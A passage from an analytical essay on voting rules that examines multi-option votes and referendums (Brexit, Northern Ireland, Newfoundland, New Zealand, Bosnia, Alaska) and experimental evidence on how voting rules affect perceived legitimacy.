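|---|---|---|---|
| A public vote to confirm any deal | 268 | 295 | 27 |
| Customs union | 264 | 272 | 8 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237 | 307 | 70 |
| Common Market 2.0 | 188 | 283 | 95 |
| Cancelling Brexit to avoid leaving without a deal | 184 | 293 | 109 |
| Leaving without a deal | 160 | 400 | 240 |
| Contingent preferential arrangements | 139 | 422 | 283 |
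| Membership of the European Free Trade Association and the EEA | 65 | 377 | 312 |

Every option failed, as in the village council when members voted yes only to their favourite. The public vote had the most ayes and would have won if MPs had treated the ballot as an approval vote, but the customs union lost by the smallest margin, so it is unclear which option came closest. The two options were also compatible, since an MP could support a customs union and a referendum to confirm it.

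The first round was meant to produce a shortlist. According to the Institute for Government's *Indicative votes on Brexit*, people had expected the second round to use a method more likely to identify a single option. Instead, on 1 April MPs held yes/no votes on four options and rejected them all. Two days later they voted against holding a third round.

Some critics thought a different voting method, such as instant-runoff or majority judgment, would have worked better. One complaint, quoted on an LSE blog, was that a yes/no ballot forced people to treat a tolerable compromise as equal to the outcome they really wanted. Because MPs never ranked the options, nobody knows whether there was a Condorcet winner. Sayer (2019) estimated "how much Brexit" each motion would deliver and constructed hypothetical rankings in three ways.

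A ranked ballot would almost certainly have produced a winner, but the government would still have needed majorities to pass the legislation. Another LSE post suggests that the parties failed partly because they had little experience of working together. The case shows that separate yes/no votes can end without a decision. The Hansard Society notes that this also happened in 2003, when no option for reforming the House of Lords won a majority, and that two contradictory options won majorities in 2007.

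### A border poll that one side boycotted

On 8 March 1973 voters in Northern Ireland could choose between remaining in the UK and joining the Republic of Ireland. The British government hoped the poll would take the border out of politics. The main nationalist parties called for a boycott because they thought borders drawn to protect unionism had predetermined the result (The Detail, *Days since Brexit*).

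McKenna's *Referendum ('Border Poll') (NI)* lists 591,820 votes for the UK and 6,463 for a united Ireland, on a turnout of 58.7 percent. The 98.9 percent majority is a poor measure of opinion in Northern Ireland because most nationalists boycotted the poll. But the boycott did not change the winner, since 57.5 percent of the whole electorate voted for the UK. If everyone who stayed away had voted for a united Ireland, it would still have lost by about 592,000 to 432,000.

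The ballot offered no compromise. Independence, for example, was not an option, according to ARK's *The Referendums of 1973 and 1975*. Adding options would not by itself have dealt with the nationalists' objection, because a majority's favourite would still have won under plurality or instant-runoff voting. It could have lost under the Borda count. With three options, an option is sure to win a Borda count only if more than two-thirds of voters rank it first, and the UK option may have had fewer. Nobody knows whether nationalists would have voted on those terms, or whether unionists would have accepted losing despite having a majority.

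The British government had planned to repeat the poll every ten years, but in 1983 the Northern Ireland secretary, Jim Prior, decided against it because the result seemed obvious. The Belfast Agreement of 1998, also known as the Good Friday Agreement, allows another border poll. Emerson (2023), in *A multi-option, preferential border poll?*, objects that the agreement lets people rank candidates in elections but not options in this referendum. He wants a citizens' assembly to draw up a list of about five options and use the modified Borda count to find the most acceptable. One of his suggestions is a federation of Wales, Ireland, Scotland and England.

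### Newfoundland and New Zealand

Emerson often cites Newfoundland's 1948 referendum as a successful multi-option vote. Newfoundland had given up self-government in the 1930s and was governed by a commission appointed by Britain. In Emerson's account, Westminster first offered two options, residents objected, and the third option added in response won.

Other accounts differ on both points. According to The Hub, it was Newfoundland's own National Convention that voted against listing the third option, confederation with Canada. Joseph Smallwood, who led the campaign for confederation, collected about 60,000 names on a petition, and London then agreed to include it. Nor did confederation win the three-way vote. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums* gives these results:

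| Option | 3 June | 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government (a return to self-government) | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
| Confederation with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
| Government by the commission | 22,311 (14.3%) | Not on the ballot |

Newfoundland joined Canada under the two-round rule, but would have become self-governing again under plurality. The voting rule clearly affected the result, although some voters may have changed their minds between the rounds.

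We can't tell whether the two-round rule found the best compromise, because voters marked only one option. The commission had the fewest first choices and dropped out, as C does under instant-runoff in the 40-35-25 example. But if nine in ten supporters of each of the other options ranked the commission second, it would have beaten both head-to-head.

The multi-option vote did not make the debate less divisive either. Before the second round, confederates tried to win over Protestants by emphasising the Catholic Church's role in the first. The Orange Association, a Protestant organisation, sent its members a letter condemning "efforts at sectional domination". In the second round, the Avalon Peninsula voted 66 percent for responsible government, while the other districts voted 70 percent for confederation.

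New Zealand's 1992 referendum on its electoral system was also less simple than the five-option referendum Emerson describes, because the ballot had two parts. Part A asked whether to keep first past the post, and Part B asked which of four alternatives voters preferred. According to a leaflet reproduced by IFES, people could answer Part B even if they wanted no change. Supporters of the existing system could therefore have voted for whichever alternative they thought would be easiest to beat later.

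If that happened, it did not affect the result. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, reports that 84.7 percent voted for change and 70.5 percent chose mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes. If the same people answered both parts, at least 55 percent voted for both change and MMP. FairVote's *New Zealanders Choose PR* puts MMP's share at 65 percent, which would lower that minimum to about half. Either way, MMP would have easily won a single five-way plurality vote, so the choice of rule probably made little difference.

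FairVote calls the four-way choice a failed attempt to divide the reformers. Because a separate question asked whether to change the system at all, splitting votes among the four alternatives could not save the existing one. NZHistory reports that turnout was only 55 percent, compared with 85 percent for the binding run-off held with the 1993 general election. MMP won the run-off too, but by a much narrower margin of 54 percent to 46.

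### The Belfast meetings

In 1985 the British and Irish governments signed the Anglo-Irish Agreement, which unionists opposed with the slogan "Ulster says no". In response, the New Ireland Group, led by John Robb, held a public meeting in May 1986 at which people could vote for options but not against them. The meeting was in the students' union at Queen's University Belfast.

Emerson, who was involved, has described the meeting several times. More than 200 people came, including members of Sinn Féin, the Official Unionists and the political wing of the Ulster Defence Association, a loyalist paramilitary group. Of the main parties, only the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) stayed away. Participants debated Northern Ireland's constitutional status and discussed the options in workshops. They then voted for one option or ranked several, using a points system that Emerson later discovered Borda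 had already invented. There were twelve options according to his account in *Decision-making*, but ten according to the Community Relations Council's *Letter from Ukraine*.

The winner was devolution and power-sharing in Northern Ireland, under an agreement between Belfast, Dublin and London. Emerson calls this a small version of the Belfast Agreement, twelve years early. The two are similar, and getting these groups to vote together during the conflict was an achievement. But his accounts do not say who counted the votes or what each option scored, so readers cannot check from them how broad the support was. The participants had also chosen to attend a meeting about compromise, and the DUP, whose agreement would have been hardest to get, was absent.

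The group held another meeting in 1991, with electronic counting and a guest from Sarajevo. The consensus coefficients that Electowiki publishes come from neither meeting but from the 2023 seminar at Queen's University on a future border poll:

| Option | Consensus coefficient |
|---|---|
| A two-part federal Ireland | 0.76 |
| A four-part federal Ireland | 0.71 |
| An Anglo-Celtic federation | 0.67 |
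| A united Ireland | 0.62 |
| An independent Northern Ireland | 0.52 |
| The status quo | 0.29 |
| A united British Isles | 0.10 |

Electowiki gives no source for these figures and does not report how many people took part or who counted the votes. Few committed unionists seem to have taken part. Anyone who ranked all seven options with the status quo first gave it full marks, so at most 29 percent of participants can have done so.

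The list of options may have affected the result too. Three of the options were forms of all-Ireland state, so anyone who preferred all three to the status quo could rank the status quo no higher than fourth. As the examples with added options showed, similar proposals can help one another under the Borda count. The seminar therefore shows that people can use the method to discuss the border, but it is not evidence that Northern Ireland would accept a federal Ireland.

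### Borda and approval voting in regular use

A few countries have used versions of the Borda count in official elections. Slovenia uses one to elect the members of parliament who represent its Italian and Hungarian minorities. Only about 42 percent of voters there rank a second candidate, so most ballots don't show whom the voter would accept as a compromise.

Kiribati's members of parliament used a Borda count from 1979 to 2002 to choose which presidential candidates would appear on the national ballot. Each member ranked four candidates, however many were standing. If first to fourth places earned 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, a member could deny a strong rival three points by leaving them off the list instead of ranking them second. The political scientist Benjamin Reilly reported in *Social Choice in the South Seas* that members voted strategically in this way and kept popular candidates off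 the ballot.

The voting in Kiribati looks like the "most dangerous rival" strategy at the French Academy. In both places, a small group of people who knew one another's loyalties decided who could win an important office. Kiribati is therefore better evidence about burying than the experiments in which participants never learned how others had voted.

Nauru uses a different scale to elect its parliament. A first place earns 1 point, a second ½, a third ⅓ and so on. B would still win the 51-49 example, with 74.5 points to A's 67.3. C would narrowly win the 40-35-25 example, with 62.5 points to B's 60.8 and A's 60.

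The scale may limit burying when there are many candidates. With ten candidates, a voter who moves a rival from second place to last raises their favourite's lead over that rival from 0.5 points to 0.9, compared with a rise from one point to nine under Borda. But the scale gives no such protection in the 51-49 example, where 44 of A's supporters could defeat B by ranking it last, compared with 48 under Borda. Researchers have studied Nauru's elections too little to say how often such strategies succeed.

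Approval voting has a shorter record in public elections in the United States. Voters in Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it in 2018, and the city first used it in 2020. A 2025 state law banned both approval voting and ranked-choice voting in North Dakota. St. Louis, Missouri, adopted approval voting in 2020 for non-partisan primaries, in which the two candidates with the most approvals advance to a final vote. A 2024 amendment to Missouri's constitution banned ranked-choice voting but exempted the St. Louis system.

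In the St. Louis mayoral elections of 2021 and 2025, the candidate with the most approvals in the primary also won the final vote. This suggests that the majority did not reject the approval winner. The results do not show that approval voting produced a better compromise than plurality would have, because approval ballots do not record how voters ranked the candidates.

### Did majority votes help cause wars?

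Emerson also claims that majority voting caused or worsened several wars. His most detailed example is Bosnia. By his figures, the population was about 40 percent Muslim, 30 percent Orthodox and 20 percent Catholic, groups that roughly correspond to Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. No group had a majority, but any two could outvote the third.

In early 1992, under pressure from the European Community, Bosnia held a referendum on independence. Bosniaks and Croats voted in favour, while most Serbs boycotted it. Turnout was 63.7 percent, and 99.7 percent of the votes were for independence. Barricades went up in Sarajevo on the day of the vote, and war followed. In openDemocracy, Emerson writes that the referendum "started the war". He also quotes a 1999 claim in the Sarajevo newspaper *Oslobodjenje* that all the wars in the former Yugoslavia had begun with a referendum.

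The vote plausibly made things worse. It set a date for a decision the Serbs could not win, offered them no compromise to vote for, and turned an argument about several possible futures into a contest between two sides.

But the conflict had other causes and was already well advanced. Yugoslavia was breaking up, and there had been heavy fighting in Croatia in 1991. Bosnian Serb leaders had held their own vote that November and proclaimed a separate republic in January 1992, weeks before the referendum. They had support from Serbia's government and access to the Yugoslav army's weapons. They would probably have resisted independence whatever voting method Bosnia had used. The referendum also doesn't easily explain the later war between Bosniaks and Croats, since both groups had voted for independence.

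Emerson also discusses Croatia, where, by his account, Croats voted to leave Yugoslavia a week after Serb enclaves had voted to stay. In Crimea in 2014, Russia held a referendum as part of a military occupation that had already started, and many Crimean Tatars boycotted it. His evidence from Rwanda is mainly about colonial identity cards and the slogan "We are the majority", which the militia that carried out the 1994 genocide used. This evidence shows how dangerous it can be to treat a majority as entitled to rule, but the genocide did not follow from a vote between two options.

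He also traces Stalin's terror back to a vote of 19 to 17 at a Russian socialist congress in 1903, which gave the Bolsheviks their name. But the Bolsheviks seized power in a coup in 1917 and lost the elections held soon afterwards, so their power did not come from a majority vote.

A longer list of such cases could not settle the matter, because Emerson starts with wars and looks for votes that preceded them. To test his claim, we would also need to look at similar disputes in which people held a majority vote and did not go to war. One is Newfoundland's run-off, which ended peacefully although it was close and sectarian and decided whether the country would continue to exist. In 1998 a majority-vote referendum approved the Belfast Agreement, which replaced majority rule in Northern Ireland with power-sharing.

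Causation can also run the other way, because governments often hold independence referendums when a state is already falling apart. A fair comparison would match disputes that were equally tense before the vote, including some decided by multi-option votes, but there are hardly any of those. In *The Problem with Majority Rule*, Emerson points out that his institute warned against two-option votes in Bosnia, the Caucasus, South Sudan and Ukraine before the violence there. Those warnings deserve some credit, but their value as predictions depends on how many similar warnings turned out to be wrong.

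A weaker version of the claim has better support. Groups that expect to lose a two-option vote on sovereignty may refuse to take part, as most nationalists did in Northern Ireland and most Serbs did in Bosnia. The result then shows which side is larger but does not settle the dispute.

### Vetoes and citizens' assemblies

Requiring consent from both sides is one way to keep majority rule from leaving a minority with nothing. Northern Ireland has tried both majority rule and required consent. McLean recounts that the law creating Northern Ireland in 1920 required proportional elections, but a unionist government abolished them in 1929. Since 1998, nationalists have had a guaranteed share of power, and some decisions need support from both communities.

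McLean argues that this system can lead to deadlock, and that it encourages voters and parties to identify with one community or the other, which can make the division permanent. In The Irish Times' *Majority voting must change, new electoral reform group argues*, Emerson also said the consent requirement would perpetuate division, though he called it an improvement on simple majority voting.

McLean compares how the two parts of Ireland dealt with same-sex marriage. In Northern Ireland, the DUP used the cross-community veto to block it in 2015. In the Republic, a constitutional convention proposed it, voters approved it in a 2015 referendum, and parliament then passed the legislation.

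The Republic took a similar route on abortion. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people considered several ways of relaxing a constitutional ban. It recommended removing the ban and letting parliament regulate abortion, which is what happened. McLean concludes that some institutions produce consensus better than others, and that Emerson is too attached to one method.

Voters in the Republic of Ireland made the final decisions on same-sex marriage and abortion in yes/no referendums, after a representative or randomly selected group had discussed the options. These reforms did not depend on a Borda count. A majority vote may work better when people have first had a chance to work out what the question should be.

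But the Republic did not have to win the consent of two communities with a recent history of violence. Same-sex marriage also had majority support in both parts of Ireland, so it shows the drawbacks of a veto more clearly than its benefits. On another issue, the same veto might stop a majority from imposing something a minority had good reason to fear.

The Irish Times' *Indicative voting* reports that members of the Citizens' Assembly also tried several voting methods and, partly as a result, concluded in 2018 that future referendums should be able to offer more than two options. By Emerson's account, Ireland had still not held such a referendum by July 2026.

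He has had no more success with the parties in Belfast. In 2004 he asked the city council whether its two sides would adopt a method for reaching consensus with each other. Neither side wanted to.

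## Legitimacy: do people accept the result more under one rule

Emerson based his proposal to Belfast's councillors on the prediction that a side that misses its first choice will accept a compromise more readily than an outright defeat. Researchers cannot test this with ballots alone, so they have to study the voters.

### What perceived legitimacy means

The psychologist Tom Tyler defines legitimacy as a belief that authorities, institutions and social arrangements are "appropriate, proper, and just". For a vote, this means believing that people had a chance to be heard, that the process was fair, and that the result is acceptable. A voter can hold some of these beliefs without the others. In the village council, a member who wanted the garden might agree that her ranked ballot recorded her views and that the chair counted it fairly, yet still refuse to help build the footpath.

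Whether people accept a rule is a separate question from whether it is justified. Popularity does not make the arguments of May, Young and Maskin stronger or weaker. People may accept a bad rule because they grew up with it, or reject a good one because it left them worse off. In the 51-49 example, Maskin's conditions favour B, but the 51 voters who put A first may still not accept B.

### Four ballots in Zurich

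The most direct comparison comes from Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues (2024), in *How voting rules impact legitimacy*. In July 2021 they ran an online experiment with a laboratory at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. All 120 participants used four kinds of ballot, in this order:

- a single mark for one option, which the researchers call majority voting
- a choice of approve (1), neutral (0) or disapprove (−1) for each option
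- range voting, with a score from 0 to 4 for each option
- the modified Borda count

The researchers told participants that, on every ballot, the option with the highest total would win, so the experiment varied what voters could write and kept the counting as similar as possible. Participants first voted for their favourite colour, then on four questions about COVID-19 (vaccines, intensive care, protection and lockdown), each with five options.

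After voting on colours, and again after voting on COVID-19, participants rated each ballot from 0 to 4 on one statement, which began "I would comply with the result and accept it as fair" and added that the result reflected their own and others' opinions. The statement combines all three parts of legitimacy. Hausladen and colleagues defend this by citing earlier work in which answers about acceptance, fairness, trust and representation were closely correlated. But a low rating does not show which part a participant was unhappy about.

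The winner often depended on the type of ballot. The colour results come from the supplement to a draft of Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues' *Preferential voting prevails as most legitimate in polarized decision-making contexts* (2023). Numbers stand for the five options on each COVID-19 question.

| Topic | Single mark | Approve, neutral or disapprove | Range | Modified Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
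| Colour | Blue | Yellow | Blue | Red |
| Vaccines | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Intensive care | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Protection | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lockdown | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Hausladen and colleagues conclude that the choice of ballot matters most when preferences are polarised. Of the four COVID-19 questions, protection had the lowest standard deviation and scored low on divisiveness (the gap between the scores of voters on opposite sides), and every ballot produced the same winner. Intensive care had the highest standard deviation, and the ballots produced three different winners.

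The pattern is suggestive, but four questions are too few to establish it. The standard deviation here measures how far apart one voter's scores are, so it would be high if all voters held the same strong views. The colour vote also had three winners, though colours are not a very polarising subject. Some participants changed their favourite between ballots, so the table does not compare four counts of the same set of preferences.

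### How people rated the ballots

On colours, the median rating was 3 for every ballot. On COVID-19, it was 1 for the single-mark ballot and, according to the article, 3 for each of the others. The averages in the draft's supplement show clearer differences between the ballots.

| Ballot | Average rating, colours | Average rating, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Single mark | 2.26 | 1.73 |
| Approve, neutral or disapprove | 2.59 | 2.60 |
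| Modified Borda | 2.84 | 2.74 |
| Range | 2.96 | 3.21 |

Range voting did best on both topics. The supplement lists a COVID-19 median of 4 for range voting, which would put it above the modified Borda count on that measure too.

The published text is unreliable on how range and modified Borda compare. Hausladen and colleagues write that participants found the two ballots equally legitimate on COVID-19 but preferred range on colours, whereas the tests in their supplement show the reverse. Participants rated range significantly higher on COVID-19 (p = 0.0007, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if people had no real preference between the two ballots), but the difference on colours was not significant (p = 0.45). The averages fit the tests, and the significance marks in the article's figure appear in the same order as in the supplement, so Hausladen and colleagues seem to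 have swapped the two topics in the text.

The slip matters because the paper tries to explain why the modified Borda count caught up with range voting on COVID-19, when the tests show that it didn't. The suggested reason is that the modified Borda count makes voters exclude an option, which suits policies that people strongly dislike.

With the swapped topics corrected, the modified Borda count clearly beat the single-mark ballot on both topics. It was not significantly better than the ballot with only approve, neutral and disapprove (p = 0.11 on colours and 0.43 on COVID-19). People seem to have valued being able to express more than a single choice. There is no sign that they valued ranking in particular, and the ballot they liked best does not require it.

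The subject of the vote also affected the ratings. The modified Borda count's lead over the single mark grew from 0.58 points on colours to 1.02 on COVID-19, and range's lead grew from 0.70 to 1.48, mainly because ratings for the single mark fell. Ratings for range rose slightly (p = 0.04), and those for the other two ballots hardly changed. A single mark may be good enough for choosing a colour, so a club may not need to replace every show of hands with a ranking.

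### The third who changed their answers

The researchers classed 32.8 percent of participants as inconsistent voters because they did not put the same option on top in all four ballots. These participants rated the modified Borda count lower than consistent voters did, averaging 2.44 against 2.91, and also rated range lower, at 2.93 against 3.36. They rated the single mark somewhat higher, at 2.00 against 1.57, though that difference was not quite significant. Inconsistent voters did not rate the modified Borda count significantly higher than the single mark.

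Hausladen and colleagues think that detailed ballots burden people whose preferences are vague. That is plausible, but the inconsistent group would also include anyone who liked two options equally, marked one of them on the first ballot and ranked the other first on the last. Others in the group may have misunderstood the Borda ballot or stopped paying attention.

Their remedy is to announce which round will count, then let the public vote in several rounds, starting with a single mark and ending with range voting. Early rounds might help undecided people work out what they want. They would also show everyone who the main rivals are, which a voter needs to know to bury a rival under the Borda count.

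One result supports the idea that people like a ballot that fits their opinions. Range voting got its best ratings from participants who gave high scores to several options but not to all. Those who liked only one option, or scored every option highly, had less use for the scale and rated range voting lower.

### What the ratings leave open

The sample was small and young, with an average age of 25, and many participants had a degree. Age may affect how people rate the ballots. In the draft, ratings of the single-mark ballot rose with age from about 28, while ratings of the other ballots fell, but there were too few older participants to test this.

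The fixed order is a more serious problem. Everyone used the single mark first and the modified Borda count last, and then rated all four ballots side by side. After three more detailed ballots, a single mark may look cruder than it would to most real voters, who have used nothing else. Fatigue could have counted against the modified Borda count. Hausladen and colleagues chose this order because they expected people to find the ballots easier if each built on the one before, but as a result they cannot separate a ballot's merits from the effect of its position in the order.

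The experiment also didn't test reactions to losing. Participants gave the reported ratings just after voting, and "I would comply with the result" is easy to agree with before knowing the result. The researchers checked whether people's views on COVID-19 affected their ratings by sorting participants into three groups on each question. None of 16 tests found a significant difference. This suggests that people were rating the ballots and not the policies, but it doesn't show how people with a minority view would rate the ballots after learning that their view had lost.

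*The Impact of Consensus-Orientation on Legitimacy Ratings*, the registration that Hausladen (2021) filed before the experiment, describes a final stage in which participants would see the outcomes and rate the ballots again, giving 16 more ratings each. She also planned for 200 to 300 participants. Neither the draft nor the article reports ratings from that stage, and the article leaves the effect of winning or losing to future research. One participant's comment that "the outcome surprised me a little" suggests that at least some people did see results. Ratings from the final stage, if they exist, would be more useful for judging Emerson's prediction than all the published ones.

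### Does ranking an option mean accepting it?

Emerson makes an argument that would reduce the need for such evidence. He holds that by ranking an option, people show some willingness to accept it, so a full set of rankings already contains a kind of consent.

His own counting rule, the modified Borda count, undermines this because it gives longer ballots more points. A voter who finds only two of ten options acceptable still has a strong reason to rank the other eight, and ranking them for the points is poor evidence of goodwill.

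The last place on the ballot means even less, because filling it in cannot change the winner. A voter who ranks nine of ten options gives each of them one point less than if she had also ranked the tenth, which gets zero points instead of one. The gaps between the options stay the same. In the 51-49 example, B would win by 47 points whether its supporters ranked A third or left it off.

In the Zurich ratings, range voting scored higher for compliance than the modified Borda count. This is a rough test of whether ranking options commits people to accepting them. If it did, we might expect the modified Borda count to score highest, because a voter using range voting can give an option zero without promising anything.

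The same public data allow a sharper test. Participants could disapprove of an option on the second ballot and then rank it on the fourth. If they often did both, ranking an option doesn't imply accepting it. Hausladen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Under Dong and colleagues' veto rules, voters say directly which options they could accept. This is a more promising way to gauge acceptance than inferring it from a ranking, but voters still answer before they know the result.

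### People who actually lost

Hausladen and colleagues cite an experiment by Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien (2022), which found that people saw participatory decisions as fairer than decisions by representatives, even when the outcome was unfavourable. But the experiment compared who decides, so it doesn't show that losing is easier to accept under one voting rule than another.

Evidence about ballots comes from the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend part of the public budget. Such votes usually fund the most popular projects until the money runs out. Under an alternative called equal shares, each voter controls an equal share of the budget, and a project is funded only if its supporters' shares can cover its cost.

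Suppose 100 residents have 100,000 francs to spend, or 1,000 each, and 60 of them want a playground costing 90,000. The usual method would build it and leave 10,000 for everyone else. Under equal shares, the playground fails because its supporters have only 60,000 between them. Cheaper projects that appeal to them and to the other 40 can then win.

Evangelos Pournaras, a co-author of the Zurich study, argues for combining equal shares with ballots that let people spread points over several projects. According to his summary of the evidence in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst of Upgrading Democracy* (2026), these methods produced 24 percent more winning projects, and residents found them fairer even if they did not win. He is an advocate of the methods, but the fairness finding is still the closest thing here to direct evidence of losers' consent.

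The evidence from Aarau does not carry over easily to a choice of one option. A budget can pay for many projects, so a resident whose favourite fails may still get something else she wanted. But Northern Ireland cannot both join a united Ireland and stay in the United Kingdom. The Borda count can handle such choices by letting a third option win, but the Aarau evidence does not show whether both sides would accept it.

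To find out, researchers could give groups the preferences in the 51-49 example, assign each group a voting rule at random, announce the winner and then ask everyone whether they accept it. Since plurality elects A and the Borda count elects B in that example, a difference in acceptance could come from the rule or from the winner. Other groups would therefore need preferences for which both rules elect the same option, so that any difference in acceptance between those groups must come from the rule.

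The researchers would also have to account for self-interest, since people may support a rule only because they expect to win under it. In the 51-49 example, A's supporters benefit from plurality and B's supporters benefit from the Borda count. *Choosing an electoral rule* (Damien Bol and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment designed to separate such motives from people's values when they choose between two rules.

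### Votes to keep or drop ranked ballots

Referendums on voting rules have real consequences, and some of the voters have lived under the rule for years. In 2020 Alaskans adopted instant-runoff voting for general elections, together with an open primary in which all candidates appear on one ballot. Four years later they came close to repealing both. *Recount affirms survival of Alaska’s open primaries and ranked-choice voting system* (Alaska Current, 2024) reports that repeal failed by 743 votes out of more than 341,000 after a recount. *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, 2024) confirmed that the system would stay.

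In November 2026 a second attempt at repeal failed by a much wider margin. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reports that the unofficial count on 13 November was 53.5 percent against repeal and 46.5 percent for it, a lead of 18,655 votes. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) gives the result as 54 to 46 once officials had counted all the votes. Huang writes for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, but his figure is consistent with the earlier count. The Alaska Division of Elections marked the election results as official on 23 November.

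This is a reasonable sign that most Alaskan voters can accept the system, but it is harder to say what they like about it. The measure would have restored party primaries and single-mark ballots, and repealed rules meant to identify the sources of political donations. It was the kind of two-option vote that Emerson objects to, so someone who liked the open primary but hated ranking candidates could not vote to keep one and drop the other.

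Some people who voted to keep the system must have backed losing candidates. The Democrat Mary Peltola won the Senate race with 50.1 percent, so if the same people voted on both questions, at least 3 percent of them rejected repeal without having voted for her. The true share could be much larger. But voters in the Senate race did not have to accept a winner who had come from behind. Peltola had a majority of first choices, so no ballots had to be transferred, and she would also have won under plurality. The same was true of the new governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins.

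The losing senator, Dan Sullivan, accepted the result but not every part of the process. A Justice Department lawsuit and criminal investigations had put certification of the race in doubt, according to *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts* (Stone, 2026). The investigations followed a newspaper report that Peltola's campaign had recruited spoiler candidates, including a second man called Dan Sullivan. Those accused deny this. The senator said he accepted the certified results and trusted the investigations to answer "the questions that remain", according to the Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026).

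His complaint was about who got onto the ballot, and a different way of counting would not have settled it. He would have lost even if he had received every vote not cast for Peltola, because she had more than half.

Results elsewhere were mixed. Sumpter (2026) reports in *A big night for ranked choice voting*, also for FairVote, that voters in Longmont, Colorado, adopted ranked ballots and voters in Honolulu rejected them. Hicks (2026) reported on 10 November in *Irvine On Track To Get New Voting Method For City Council Elections* that, based on preliminary results, Irvine, California, was on track to adopt ranked ballots from 2028.

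Before that election, FairVote counted 34 wins for ranked ballots in the last 35 city votes on them (Mantell, 2026, *What to know about ranked choice voting in the midterms*). The record is impressive, but campaigners probably choose cities where they expect to win, and the count gives a small city as much weight as Honolulu, which has 70 percent of Hawaii's population. It also leaves out state decisions, including the bans on the method by Missouri's voters and North Dakota's legislators.

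All these votes concerned instant-runoff, under which an option that a majority ranks first always wins. They therefore provide little evidence about whether A's supporters in the 51-49 example would tolerate losing to B under a Borda count.

Burlington comes closer to showing how people react when a ranked count elects someone other than the first-choice leader. In 2009 Bob Kiss was re-elected mayor although Kurt Wright had more first choices, and a year later the city's voters narrowly repealed instant-runoff voting. By then Kiss was also under attack over the finances of the city's telecoms company, so the repeal may have been partly a vote against him. In 2021 Burlington voted to bring instant-runoff back for council elections.
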